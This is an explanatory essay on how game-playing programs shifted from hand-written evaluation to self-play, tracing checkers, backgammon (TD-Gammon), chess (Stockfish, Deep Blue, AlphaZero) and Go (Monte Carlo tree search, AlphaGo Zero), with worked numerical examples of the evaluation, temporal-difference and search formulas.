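# Which domains shift from human-engineered to self-play AI systems, and why

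## Hand-engineered and self-play systems

A chess program cannot follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it needs some way to tell a good position from a bad one. In a hand-engineered system, programmers supply that judgement as rules and numbers. In self-play, the program starts without any such judgement, plays a very large number of games against copies or earlier versions of itself, and adjusts its own numbers according to who won. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, follows the field over about seventy years from hand-written heuristics to self-play. Its landmarks include Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016. Engineers working on driving, robotics and mathematical proof face the same choice between writing the judgement by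 hand and having a program learn it through practice.

### One chess position, scored twice

For a few years Stockfish, the leading open-source chess program, had both a hand-written evaluation and a learned one, and users could print the two side by side. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957* (2021) reproduces an example from a programming note by the Stockfish developer Tomasz Sobczyk. In his position, each side has a queen, two rooks, two bishops and a knight. Black has six pawns to White's five, and it is Black's turn.

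The crudest evaluation function just adds up the pieces. Lai (2015), in *Giraffe*, a thesis on a chess program that learns, gives the usual values: queen 9, rook 5, bishop 3, knight 3, pawn 1. White's pieces come to 33 and Black's to 34, so White is one pawn down and the score is −1. (By convention a negative number favours Black.)

Stockfish's hand-written evaluation refines that count. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, set it out as a weighted sum:

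v = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + … + φₙwₙ

Each φ is a feature, something the program can measure on the board, such as how many squares a bishop can reach. Each w is a weight, the amount that one unit of the feature adds to the score. People chose the features and set the weights by a mixture of manual and automatic tuning. The code reprinted on a University of Vermont page computes most terms for White, swaps the colours, computes them again for Black and subtracts. For Sobczyk's position, with the weights for the middle of the game, the terms are as follows, in pawns.

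| Term | What it measures | White minus Black |
|---|---|---|
| Material | pieces on the board, and how well they combine | −0.94 |
| Pawn structure | isolated, backward or supported pawns | +0.16 |
| Piece placement | knights, bishops, rooks and queens on good squares | +0.06 |
| Mobility | squares the pieces can reach | +0.83 |
| King safety | attackers near the king, pawns sheltering it | −0.27 |
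| Threats | pieces under attack or undefended | −0.46 |
| Passed pawns | pawns with no enemy pawn left to stop them | −0.79 |
| Space | safe empty squares on a player's own side | +0.37 |

The sum is −1.03, allowing for rounding. Stockfish has a second set of weights for the endgame, in which Black's extra pawn lowers White's score by about twice as much. After the program's final adjustments, the hand-written evaluation is −1.00, the same as the crude count.

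The neural network in the same program gives +1.54, which puts White ahead by about a pawn and a half. Its inputs record which piece stands on which square. It multiplies and adds these through several layers, using a great many weights that nobody chose individually, and it has no separate term for king safety. Sobczyk's display probes the network indirectly, by removing one piece at a time and recording how much the score changes. By this measure, White's queen, deep in Black's position on d8, is worth 12.4 pawns, while Black's queen, which has only one safe square to move to, is worth 5.04. The network also splits its score into a material part, which favours Black by 0.57, and a positional part, which favours White by 2.12. Both evaluations therefore put Black ahead on material, but they differ in how much weight they give the rest of the position.

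Neither number settles who stands better. Developers settle that kind of dispute in bulk, by playing games, and they express the result in Elo ratings. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A gap of 100 Elo points means an expected score of 0.64, and a gap of 400 means 0.91. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that the version with the network won 24,193 games, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264 against the version without it. That is 63% of the points, or a gap of about 93 Elo. Elo gaps are hard to compare across games because, as Silver and colleagues point out, the many draws in high-level chess compress the scale.

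### The working vocabulary

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent observes a situation, takes an action and receives a reward. A training procedure changes the agent to increase the total reward it can expect. The agent's policy assigns a probability to each possible action. Some agents also have an evaluation function, which scores how good a situation is. Reinforcement learning researchers usually call a learned evaluation function a value function.

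Search means looking ahead before acting. Lai puts the average number of legal moves in chess at about 35 and the length of a game at about 80 single moves, and cites an estimate of 10^123 for the full tree of continuations. A conventional program therefore looks a limited distance ahead, assumes that the opponent will pick the strongest reply each time, and applies the evaluation function where each line stops. This method is called minimax. Alpha-beta search speeds up minimax by skipping lines that cannot affect the choice. Monte Carlo tree search instead samples continuations, mostly from promising moves, and averages the resulting evaluations.

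A simulator is a program that computes what happens after each action, so a system can practice without real trials. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of neural tree search outside game-playing, distinguishes between simulators that only run forward from their current state and those that can compute the next state from any state. The first kind is enough for practice, but search needs the second. A verifier is an automatic procedure that decides whether, or how well, an attempt succeeded. The rules of chess provide both a simulator and a verifier, since they determine which positions can follow and who has won. For driving, engineers have to build the simulator and then debate what counts as success.

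A few words from game theory also matter. In a zero-sum game one side's gain equals the other's loss. Chess fits and driving does not, because a collision costs both drivers. Hidden information means that one player knows facts about the state of the game that another does not, as with the private cards in poker. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, write the condition for each player i as

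uᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ*) ≥ uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ*) for every alternative πᵢ

where u is the payoff, π* marks the equilibrium strategies and −i stands for everyone except player i. In rock-paper-scissors the equilibrium is to play each option a third of the time at random. The game also exposes a weakness of naive self-play. A learner that has settled on rock gets beaten by a copy that has learned paper, which loses to scissors, which loses to rock, and the training can go round indefinitely without producing a better player.

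### Where the judgement comes from

A system can take its judgement from knowledge that people write down, from records of human play, or from experience it generates itself. Stockfish's table of terms is hand-written knowledge. Silver and colleagues describe two examples that use human records. DeepChess is a neural network that learned to compare positions from a database of expert games. Kaneko and Hoki tuned about a million features of a shogi (Japanese chess) program until its search tended to select the moves that experts had chosen. With human records, the programmer doesn't have to explain why a move is good, but the method still depends on games that people have played.

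AlphaZero, the program that Silver and colleagues present, generates its own experience. It followed AlphaGo Zero, which had learned Go from self-play alone. A single network takes in a position and puts out a probability for each move, **p**, and an estimate of the result, v. The weights start at random, so at first both outputs are worthless. For each move of a training game, AlphaZero runs 800 simulated continuations by Monte Carlo tree search, guided by the network. The number of visits each move receives gives a second, usually better, set of move probabilities, **π**, and the program picks its move from those. At the end of the game the rules supply a result z: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce

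l = (z − v)² − **π**·log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first part of the training loss penalises wrong forecasts of the game's result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards the search's, and the third keeps the weights from growing too large. The improved network then guides the search in the next games, which makes the search stronger, and the cycle repeats. For chess, it ran through 44 million games.

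A system can combine different sources of knowledge. Stockfish's first neural networks learned to reproduce the scores that a moderate-depth search had given to millions of positions. Nobody wrote the networks' features or weights by hand, but the networks didn't learn from game results either.

### Self-play and learning from checked attempts

Self-play in the strict sense requires another player. Zhang and colleagues define it by an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. *Beyond Games* distinguishes two roles for the other copy. It makes every second move, which creates new situations for the learner, and it determines the reward, because the learner wins only by beating it.

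Many systems called self-play have no other player. A single learner attempts a task, such as writing a proof or a piece of code, and a verifier scores the result. For language models, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *CPMobius* (2026) describes as training on binary feedback from programs that check answers against known correct ones.

One reason for the confusion is that both methods let a system improve using data it generated itself, without human examples of good play, and they share some techniques. The review found papers that used "self-play" for single-player problems, apparently because they had borrowed AlphaZero's tree search. In others, the learner tried to beat its own previous best score, which the review instead calls self-competition. Outside games, the review could attribute actual self-play to only one work, plus a handful in which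 two different networks took unequal roles.

Language-model researchers use the term "self-play" even more loosely. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) count self-training as self-play and describe the standard loop as proposing a task, solving it and evaluating the answer. *KnowRL* (2025) applies the term to a model that rewards agreement among its own repeated judgements, with no opponent or outside check.

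The Absolute Zero Reasoner is hard to classify because one language model both writes coding problems and solves them, earning rewards for both. Although this resembles a contest between copies, a code environment validates each problem and determines the correct answer. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) concludes that the system is "effectively RLVR [reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards] over a proposer-induced task distribution". On that reading, which seems right, the model learns from checked attempts at problems whose order and difficulty it sets itself.

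In self-play, the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner, so the practice stays hard without anyone arranging it. A learner that works alone needs people or a second process to supply tasks at the right difficulty. However, its score doesn't depend on how good an opponent is. A proof that passes a sound checker is correct, while a win in self-play shows only that the learner is better than its copy.

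### What people still supply, and what counts as a shift

Silver and colleagues list what AlphaZero received, whereas other accounts of self-play often say that a program learned "from nothing". AlphaZero had perfect knowledge of the rules, which the search used to generate positions and to score finished games. People arranged its inputs as a stack of 8×8 grids, with extra grids for castling rights, repeated positions and moves without progress. To make the program explore, they added random noise scaled to the typical number of legal moves in each game. They counted overlong chess and shogi games as draws. They also designed the network and the search. The table compares this with the two versions of Stockfish.

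| Item | Stockfish, hand-written | Stockfish, first networks | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | people | people | people |
| Reward or training target | none; people tune by results | scores from a search | result of the game |
| Input features | expert concepts | basic facts about the board | basic facts about the board |
| Evaluation weights | manual and automatic tuning | training on search scores | training on its own games |
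| Network design | no network | people | people |
| Search method | alpha-beta with many chess-specific rules | the same | general tree search, designed by people |
| Starting data | none for the evaluation | millions of scored positions | none |

Starting data can matter even when a system seems to write its own. Yu and colleagues asked language models to invent training questions and measured how many distinct kinds they produced. The highest score was 12.0 without human examples and 29.1 when the prompts drew on a whole set of human-written seed questions.

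A domain shifts when its strongest systems begin to draw their judgement from self-generated experience instead of hand-written knowledge. Most of that judgement lies in three rows of the table, the input features, the evaluation weights and the starting data, and some lies in chess-specific search rules. People supply the rules of the game and the reward both before and after a shift, so neither can mark one, although some newer systems learn their own simulator from experience.

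The shift is partial when only some of these items change. Stockfish's networks replaced its expert features and hand-tuned weights, but not its search. In Meep, an earlier chess program, people wrote the evaluation features, and self-play set the weights from a random start. A programmer had to choose to include maps of the squares each side attacks and defends in Giraffe's inputs, although Lai presents Giraffe as a program that discovers all its chess knowledge by self-play.

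## Checkers, backgammon and chess, 1950–2005

Self-play is nearly as old as computer game-playing. In the 1950s, a checkers program learned from games against a copy of itself. By 2005, however, self-play had become the dominant method only in backgammon. The strongest checkers and chess programs still evaluated positions using features and weights that people had written.

### Shannon's formula and Samuel's checkers program

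Chess programmers owe their basic design to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, proposed searching ahead by minimax and scoring the positions where the search stopped. He doubted that chess had any simple formula for the exact value of a position, so he settled for an approximate one. It starts from the usual count of material, with a king worth 200 points, and then corrects for weak pawns and mobility. The version on the Chessprogramming Wiki amounts to

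score = material − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + …

D, S and I are the numbers of doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are all hard to defend, and M is the number of legal moves. Each Δ is White's number minus Black's. Suppose White is a pawn ahead but has one more doubled pawn, one more isolated pawn and eight fewer legal moves than Black. The score is 1 − 0.5 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = −0.8, which favors Black.

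Shannon picked these weights himself. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wanted his checkers program to find its own. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel gave the program the rules, "a sense of direction" and a list of features he thought might matter. He didn't tell it how much each feature counted, or even whether it was good or bad. One feature, Pole, scores a point for each of a player's men that has only empty squares around it, according to Heidelberg University lecture slides that reproduce some of the definitions. The program's evaluation was a weighted sum of such features, like Shannon's.

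To set the weights, Samuel had two copies of the program play each other. One copy kept its weights fixed while the other changed its own during the game. The learning copy scored a position directly, then scored it again by searching several moves ahead, and adjusted its weights to bring the direct score closer to the search score. Because the search score was usually more accurate, the direct scores gradually improved. When the learning copy proved stronger, the other copy received its weights.

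Tesauro (1992) points out in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* that Samuel's checkers program needed a lot of support. Samuel designed several of its features with help from checkers experts, and he had to give it a fixed intermediate goal, an advantage in pieces, as well as the goal of winning. A program that learns by matching its scores to its own search needs a fixed goal like this, because scoring every position as zero would match perfectly but lead to terrible play.

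After 8 to 10 hours of machine play, Samuel's checkers program could play better than he could. Samuel then moved away from self-play. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* describes learning from book games, using tables that score combinations of features instead of adding up separate scores. He thought this much better than the earlier weighted sum, though the program still could not outplay checkers masters. Chinook, the program that took the world title from humans in 1994, relied on a hand-tuned evaluation, deep search and stored endgames.

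### Backgammon, where search runs out

In backgammon, two players roll dice to move fifteen pieces each in opposite directions around a track of 24 points. A player who lands on a single opposing piece, called a blot, sends it back to the start. Two or more pieces on a point block the opponent from landing there. The first player to take all of their pieces off the board wins, and wins double (a gammon) if the opponent hasn't taken any off. Players can offer to double the stakes during the game.

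The dice make deep search impractical in backgammon. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, counts 21 distinct rolls at each turn and about 20 legal moves for each roll, which makes about 420 continuations per half-move, compared with 30 to 40 in chess and 8 to 10 in checkers. A backgammon program therefore has to judge positions well, because it can't search far enough ahead to correct a bad judgement.

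For years programmers tried to write that judgement down with experts' help. The best result was probably BKG, Hans Berliner's 1970s program, which won a short match against the world champion in 1979. The former world champion Bill Robertie later estimated that it would lose 0.3 to 0.4 points per game against the best humans.

Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, first tried training a program on human examples. He played 400 games of backgammon against himself and trained the program, Neurogammon, to rate the moves he chose above the alternatives. All the judgement came from Tesauro, so this was not self-play. Neurogammon's neural networks also received hand-made features that encoded concepts experts use. It won the backgammon tournament at the 1989 Computer Olympiad, but played only as well as a good intermediate human.

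### How TD-Gammon learned

Tesauro stopped using human games for training when he built TD-Gammon. Its network took the number of pieces on each point as input and estimated the chances of each outcome. To choose a move, the program scored every position it could reach and picked the best. It played both sides this way, starting with random weights. Its first games were so aimless that some lasted thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal play.

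A win at the end of a game doesn't show which of the moves deserved the credit. Temporal-difference learning, a method that Richard Sutton formalised in 1988, handles this by comparing each forecast with the next one. The later forecast takes one more roll and one more move into account, so on average it should be closer to the truth. The program adjusts its weights w after each move by

wₜ₊₁ − wₜ = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σₖ₌₁ᵗ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ

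Y is the forecast, for instance White's probability of winning. The learning rate α sets the size of each step. The gradient ∇Yₖ measures how much a forecast responds to a small change in each weight. λ, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets how far back a correction reaches. At 0 the correction affects only the latest forecast, and at 1 it affects all the earlier ones equally. Tesauro's 1992 experiments used α = 0.1 and λ = 0.7.

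Take a made-up example with one weight. White's first three forecasts are 0.50, 0.54 and 0.52. White then hits a blot, and the fourth forecast rises to 0.62. Suppose the gradients of the first three forecasts with respect to this weight are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25. The sum is

0.7² × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.439

and the change in the weight is

0.1 × (0.62 − 0.52) × 0.439 = 0.0044

The program changes a weight from 0.3000 to 0.3044 and adjusts several thousand others in the same way. All three earlier forecasts shift upwards a little, the latest one most. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next forecast. If White wins from a position with a forecast of 0.90, the difference is 1 − 0.90. Real wins and losses enter the training only through these final corrections, and over many games their influence spreads back to earlier positions.

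Tesauro trained a single network on whole games as a baseline for more sensible approaches, and did not expect much from it. Within a few thousand games, the network had learned to hit blots, play safe and build blocking points. The best network without hand-made features trained on 200,000 games, which took two weeks on an IBM workstation. Some of its internal units came to resemble features a backgammon player would recognise. One tracked who was ahead in the race, and another tracked the prospects of an attack.

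### Self-play and hand-made features

Tesauro tested each version against Gammontool, a Sun Microsystems program typical of commercial ones at the time. Human experts would beat Gammontool in about 75% of games, and beginners would beat it in about 40%. Tesauro's results separate the effect of self-play from the effect of the hand-made features reasonably well.

| Source of training | Board position only | With hand-made features |
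|---|---|---|
| One expert's move choices | 59.4% | 65% (Neurogammon) |
| Self-play | 66.2% | 71%, still improving |

Moving from human examples to self-play added six or seven percentage points, and adding the features gave another five or six. The comparison is imperfect because Neurogammon used several networks for different phases of the game. Still, self-play without the features did about as well as human examples with them, and when the two networks that saw only the board played each other, the self-taught one won 55% of 10,000 games.

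Tesauro suggests that copying an expert worked less well because the imitating networks steered into the slow blocking positions he himself favoured and then evaluated them badly. The self-taught networks tended to run and attack, so their training games were full of the positions that their style produced.

Every version of TD-Gammon that played champions used Neurogammon's features as well as self-play. Backgammon had therefore shifted only partly to self-play, since the program learned its weights from its own games but people still supplied some of its inputs.

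| Version | Self-play games | Look-ahead in half-moves | Result against leading humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | 300,000 | 1 | lost by 13 points over 51 games |
| 2.0 (1992) | 800,000 | 2 | lost by 7 points over 38 games |
| 2.1 (1993) | 1.5 million | 2 | lost by 1 point over 40 games |
| 3.1 (1998) | over 6 million | 3 | lost by 8 points over 100 games |

Matches this short are weak evidence. Even if every game were worth one point, luck alone would typically move the average over 40 games by about 0.16 points per game (1/√40), and doubled stakes increase this variation. Rollouts, in which a computer plays out each candidate move thousands of times with different dice, give better evidence. According to rollouts of the 1998 match, the human player, Malcolm Davis, lost an estimated 0.183 points per game through errors in his moves, and TD-Gammon lost an estimated 0.050. The program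 lost the match mainly because of one decision to double the stakes, which lost it 32 points. It had not learned doubling from self-play, but used a 1970s formula that Tesauro added after training.

Judging programs by rollouts is somewhat circular, since a program also plays the rollout games. But top players were convinced enough to change how they played. For 30 years, experts who opened with 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had almost always moved a piece to an exposed point, hoping to cover it on the next turn. TD-Gammon rated splitting the two rearmost pieces more highly. A few players tried this in tournaments and did well, and by 1995 the old move had almost disappeared.

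### Why it worked: the dice or the method

Tesauro attributed much of TD-Gammon's success to the dice. They force the learner into a wide range of positions, while a chess program playing itself can stay in a narrow set of lines that suit both copies. Dice and forward movement also ensure that even random games finish, so the learner always gets a result. A small change in a backgammon position usually changes the chance of winning only slightly, which is easier for a network to learn than the abrupt jumps between win, draw and loss in chess.

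Two other properties helped. Simple rules such as "blots are bad", each with a fixed weight, already produce better play than a typical human beginner's, so the network had something easy to learn first. The network could also choose good moves even when it estimated their winning chances poorly. Tesauro gives the example of two moves with true winning chances of 0.846 and 0.840. A network that estimates them at 0.842 and 0.843 picks the wrong move despite being very accurate, while much less accurate estimates of 0.719 and 0.621 lead to the right one. TD-Gammon's errors tended to be similar for similar positions, so they largely cancelled out when it compared moves.

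Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair, of Brandeis University, doubted that temporal-difference learning mattered much. Their 1996 paper, *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, replaced it with hill-climbing, about the simplest method available. They started a champion network with all 3,980 weights at zero and made a challenger by adding random noise to those weights. The two networks then played two pairs of games. Both games in a pair used the same dice, with the order of play swapped, to reduce the effect of luck. If the challenger won at least three of the four games, the champion's weights moved 5% of the way towards the challenger's. As training went on, Pollack and Blair raised the threshold to five wins out of six and then seven out of eight.

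After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a program Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. Pollack and Blair's best players reached about 45%, which they judged roughly equal to Tesauro's 1992 networks. They attributed these results to backgammon itself and to an opponent that improves along with the learner.

Pollack and Blair's longer paper, *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (1998), has better evidence for both halves of that claim. They trained some networks against a fixed opponent instead of a changing one. Learning started fast and tailed off when the opponent was weak, but started very slowly and sped up as the network began to win more often when the opponent was strong. Networks that played the current champion did better than either, apparently because their chance of winning stayed near 50%. Pollack and Blair also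 found that in games the program played against itself, each side's chance of winning typically stayed between 15% and 85% for as long as the two sides could still hit each other, so the lead could change hands and almost every move could still affect the result. In Monopoly, which also has dice, an early lead tends to grow until the game is effectively over, so they argue that randomness alone isn't enough.

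They also worried about a kind of collusion, in which two copies of a learner can settle into repeated draws, or take turns throwing games, and stop improving. They called such outcomes "mediocre stable states". Collusion is harder in backgammon because the game has no draws and a few bad early moves rarely guarantee the opponent a win.

Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, tested his old networks against Pubeval under the same conditions as Pollack and Blair. The network closest in design to theirs won 55.7% of its games, and a larger one won 60.2%. He estimated that the gap between 56% and their 40–45% equaled 400 to 550 rating points, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one. When he repeated their experiment, his network won at most 41%. Its weights stayed so small that it was in effect only adding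 up its inputs. Hill-climbing had probably found the simple rules, such as "blots are bad", but missed everything that depends on the rest of the position.

Tesauro is right about strength, because a method that can't get beyond a weighted sum doesn't explain a program that plays at master level. But Pollack and Blair are still right that backgammon suits self-play unusually well, since even a very crude learner made steady progress. Tesauro's reply doesn't refute this, and his own account of the dice supports it. None of these papers tests which property of the game matters most, for example by training the same learner on a version without dice.

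### Chess without dice

Pollack and Blair noted in 1996 that TD-Gammon had led to no comparable breakthrough in other games. Tesauro had foreseen some of the difficulties with chess. The value of a chess piece depends heavily on where the other pieces stand, so he guessed that a program using a fixed value for each piece on each square might play worse than a human beginner. A learning program would then lack the easy first step that backgammon offers. It would also need some artificial source of variety.

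Sebastian Thrun's NeuroChess (1995) combined temporal-difference learning with a neural network trained on a large collection of grandmaster games. Tesauro reported encouraging early results from its practice against GNU Chess, a free conventional program. NeuroChess improved but won only about 13% of its games against that program.

KnightCap, a chess program by Jonathan Baxter, Andrew Tridgell and Lex Weaver, did much better by playing opponents other than itself. They adapted temporal-difference learning to deep search by comparing the scores of the positions at the end of the program's expected lines of play, instead of the positions on the board. They gave it sensible values for the pieces, set its other evaluation weights to zero and let it play people and programs on an internet chess server. In three days and 308 games, its rating rose from about 1650 to about 2150, roughly from the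 level of an average club player to that of a strong one. KnightCap was clearly weaker when they trained it by self-play.

The server gave KnightCap varied positions and opponents that got stronger as it did, which TD-Gammon had got from backgammon's dice and self-play. The positions varied because different opponents played differently, and the opposition got stronger because players on a server tend to seek opponents of similar rating. When two copies of a program play each other at a deterministic game, the opposition still improves, but the positions don't vary in the same way. Programmers could try to add variety by hand. Nicol Schraudolph and colleagues had their Go learner choose some moves at random, and Jean-François Isabelle found that noise was important for a self-taught Othello program, which convincingly beat a conventional opponent of intermediate-to-advanced strength. Self-play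 was therefore still possible in deterministic games, but someone had to design the exploration, as AlphaZero's programmers later did with random noise.

### Deep Blue and the price of judgement

In May 1997, Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. It could examine about 200 million positions a second. People designed its evaluation function and set most of the weights by hand. Tesauro, whose TD-Gammon had played its first matches five years earlier, tuned some of the weights, mainly for king safety. He used a version of the comparison method from Neurogammon, which learns from human experts' moves.

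A rough calculation shows why search helped chess programs much more than backgammon programs. At three minutes a move, a program that searches 200 million positions a second can examine 36 billion per move. With 35 legal moves per chess position and no pruning, that is enough to look between six and seven half-moves ahead. Ideal alpha-beta pruning roughly doubles the depth. Backgammon has 420 continuations per half-move, so the same 36 billion positions cover only four half-moves, and pruning helps less because the program has to average over the dice.

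Most of TD-Gammon's gain over earlier programs came from better judgement rather than deeper search. Robertie estimated that version 1.0, which looked no further than its own move, would lose 0.2 to 0.25 points per game to the best humans, compared with 0.66 for the best earlier commercial program. Adding a third half-move of look-ahead to the later versions gained an estimated 0.07 to 0.08 points per game. Still, many of the program's remaining errors were technical ones in the endgame, which a deeper search would probably have fixed. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's top players, thought TD-Gammon was strong in vague positions, where a player has to rely on judgement, and less reliable where a human could calculate the answer. He considered this the reverse of the chess computers of the time.

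In chess, better evaluation also slowed the search. If a learned evaluation takes 35 times as long to compute as a hand-written one, the program searches one half-move less deeply without pruning, or about two less with ideal pruning. The learned evaluation improves the program only if it is good enough to make up for that loss. NeuroChess and KnightCap never came close to displacing the best hand-written evaluations, which the leading chess programs still used in 2005.

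## Go, 2006–2026

Two Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a 19×19 grid. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. At the end, each player scores a point for every intersection they occupy or surround, and White usually gets 7.5 extra points for moving second. In 2005, eight years after Deep Blue's chess victory, Go programs still lost to ordinary club players. By 2017, the strongest program had learned the game entirely from self-play.

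### Why hand-written judgement failed

Evaluating a position with a weighted sum of separate features works much better in chess than in Go. A chess programmer can begin by counting pieces, but Go stones are all alike, and a stone's value depends on whether its group can avoid capture, which other groups it can join, and how it affects fights that haven't started yet. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes the failure of hand-made evaluation functions in Go to this dependence on context.

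Programmers encoded a great deal of Go knowledge, mostly as patterns of stones and small searches for captures. Their programs handled many local situations well but played the whole board badly, and faster computers hardly improved them. In 1998, strong players could give a program a head start of 25 to 30 stones and still win.

Search couldn't make up for the poor evaluation of positions. Go has about 250 legal moves per turn, so searching 36 billion positions per move, as Deep Blue could, would reach only a little over four half-moves ahead without pruning, about as far as in backgammon.

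### Monte Carlo tree search

In 2006, the French programmer Rémi Coulom found a way to judge Go positions without an evaluation function. His program finished the game from a position many times with random moves and counted the wins. The play in these random games is poor, but they are fast, they finish, and the rules give each one an exact score. Backgammon players already used similar simulated games, called rollouts. Coulom ran them within a growing search tree and called the method Monte Carlo tree search.

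Each simulation starts at the current position and goes down the tree, choosing moves that have won often or that the program has hardly tried. It adds one new position at the bottom, plays a random game from there, and updates the win rate of every move on its path. The program runs more simulations on good moves, so the tree grows deepest where the play looks most promising. Plaat, who grew up with minimax, recalls that this seemed strange because the new method skipped moves on purpose. Minimax programmers made sure to try every move, since a harmless-looking one might hide a deep attack. The new method still played Go much better than minimax did.

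By 2009, such programs had reached the level of advanced amateurs. In 2012, a program called Zen, given a four-stone head start, beat the professional Takemiya Masaki. Progress then stalled below professional strength. One weakness was that a random game measures who would win if both sides played randomly, so a group that is safe only if its owner finds one exact reply looks unsafe. The programs also kept nothing from one game to the next, so they didn't learn from the experience they generated.

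### AlphaGo

DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's policy network on 30 million positions from human experts' games. Copies of the network then played each other, and a value network learned from self-play games to predict the winner. During a match, AlphaGo used both networks in a Monte Carlo tree search. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016.

Neural networks and the hardware to run them probably explain the timing, since the rules and scoring had been available to programmers for decades. According to Plaat, games researchers considered neural networks too slow and too inaccurate until 2013, when graphics processors (GPUs) made it practical for a network to learn Atari video games from the screen. Go also suited the convolutional networks of the time, which apply the same small pattern detectors everywhere on the board. Silver and colleagues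 point out that Go's rules are the same at every point, that captures depend on neighbouring points, and that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing. Chess fits less well, since pawns move only forward and a queen can cross the whole board.

Go had shifted only partly to self-play, because AlphaGo was first trained on human games. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) reports that attempts to replicate AlphaGo failed, largely because few people had access to hundreds of thousands of master-level games.

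### The AlphaGo Zero loop

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, used no human games. It also moved tree search into training. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) explains that the original AlphaGo's policy networks played each other directly during self-play. AlphaGo Zero instead used a tree search to pick every move for both sides and trained its network to imitate the search. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) had described a similar method for the board game Hex a few months earlier, with the search as "expert" and the network as "apprentice".

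The settings below come from Silver and colleagues and from Plaat.

1. The network takes in the board as 17 grids of zeros and ones: eight for the current player's stones over the last eight positions, eight for the opponent's, and one for whose turn it is. It puts out a probability P for each move and a value v, which forecasts the result on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win).

2. The program runs 1,600 simulations from the current position. At each position on the way down the tree, it takes the move a with the highest score

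   Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through a. N(a) is the number of times they chose a, N is the number of visits to the position, and c sets how much the program explores. The second term favours moves that the network rates highly and that simulations have rarely chosen.

3. When a simulation reaches a new position, the program adds it to the tree. The network's value v takes the place of Coulom's random game. The program averages v into Q for every move on the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves.

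4. The visit counts give new move probabilities

   π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ N(b)^(1/τ)

   where the sum runs over all legal moves b. For the first 30 moves of a game τ is 1, and the program picks moves in proportion to their visits, which keeps the games varied. Later it takes the most visited move.

5. At the end of the game, the rules supply the result z, which is 1 or −1. The program stores each position with its π and with z from the point of view of the player to move.

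6. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the same loss that AlphaZero later used, whose main terms are (z − v)² for the value and −**π**·log **P** for the policy.

7. The best network so far generates the games, 25,000 per round. A newly trained network takes over only if it wins at least 55% of 400 test games.

AlphaGo Zero trains its value forecasts to match the results of finished games, so it does not need a fixed intermediate goal like the one in Samuel's checkers program. Both programs learned from their own search.

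### A worked example

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The positions after these moves are worth −0.2, 0.1 and 0.6 to the player choosing. Every simulation through a move returns that move's value, though in a real search the values change as the tree deepens. Let c be 1 and Q be 0 for untried moves. N starts at 1 because the network has already evaluated the position once.

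The first simulation goes to A, the network's favourite. It returns a poor value, and B gets the next two. After seven simulations A has three visits, B has four and C has none. N is now 8, so √N is 2.83, and the scores are:

A: −0.2 + 0.6 × 2.83 / 4 = 0.22

B: 0.1 + 0.3 × 2.83 / 5 = 0.27

C: 0 + 0.1 × 2.83 / 1 = 0.28

C's first visit returns 0.6. On the next simulation, its score is 0.6 + 0.1 × 3 / 2 = 0.75, far above the others, and it gets all the remaining visits up to the twentieth.

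| Move | Network's probability | Value | Visits after 8 | Visits after 20 | Training target π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | −0.2 | 3 | 3 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.1 | 4 | 4 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.6 | 1 | 13 | 0.65 |

A player choosing moves with the network's probabilities would get an average value of −0.03, compared with 0.38 using the search's probabilities. The policy term of the loss, −π·log P, is 1.81. It would fall to 1.23 if training moved the network's probabilities to 0.45, 0.28 and 0.27, and to its minimum of 0.89 if they matched the search's exactly. If the network had predicted v = 0.1 and the player went on to win, the value term would be (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81.

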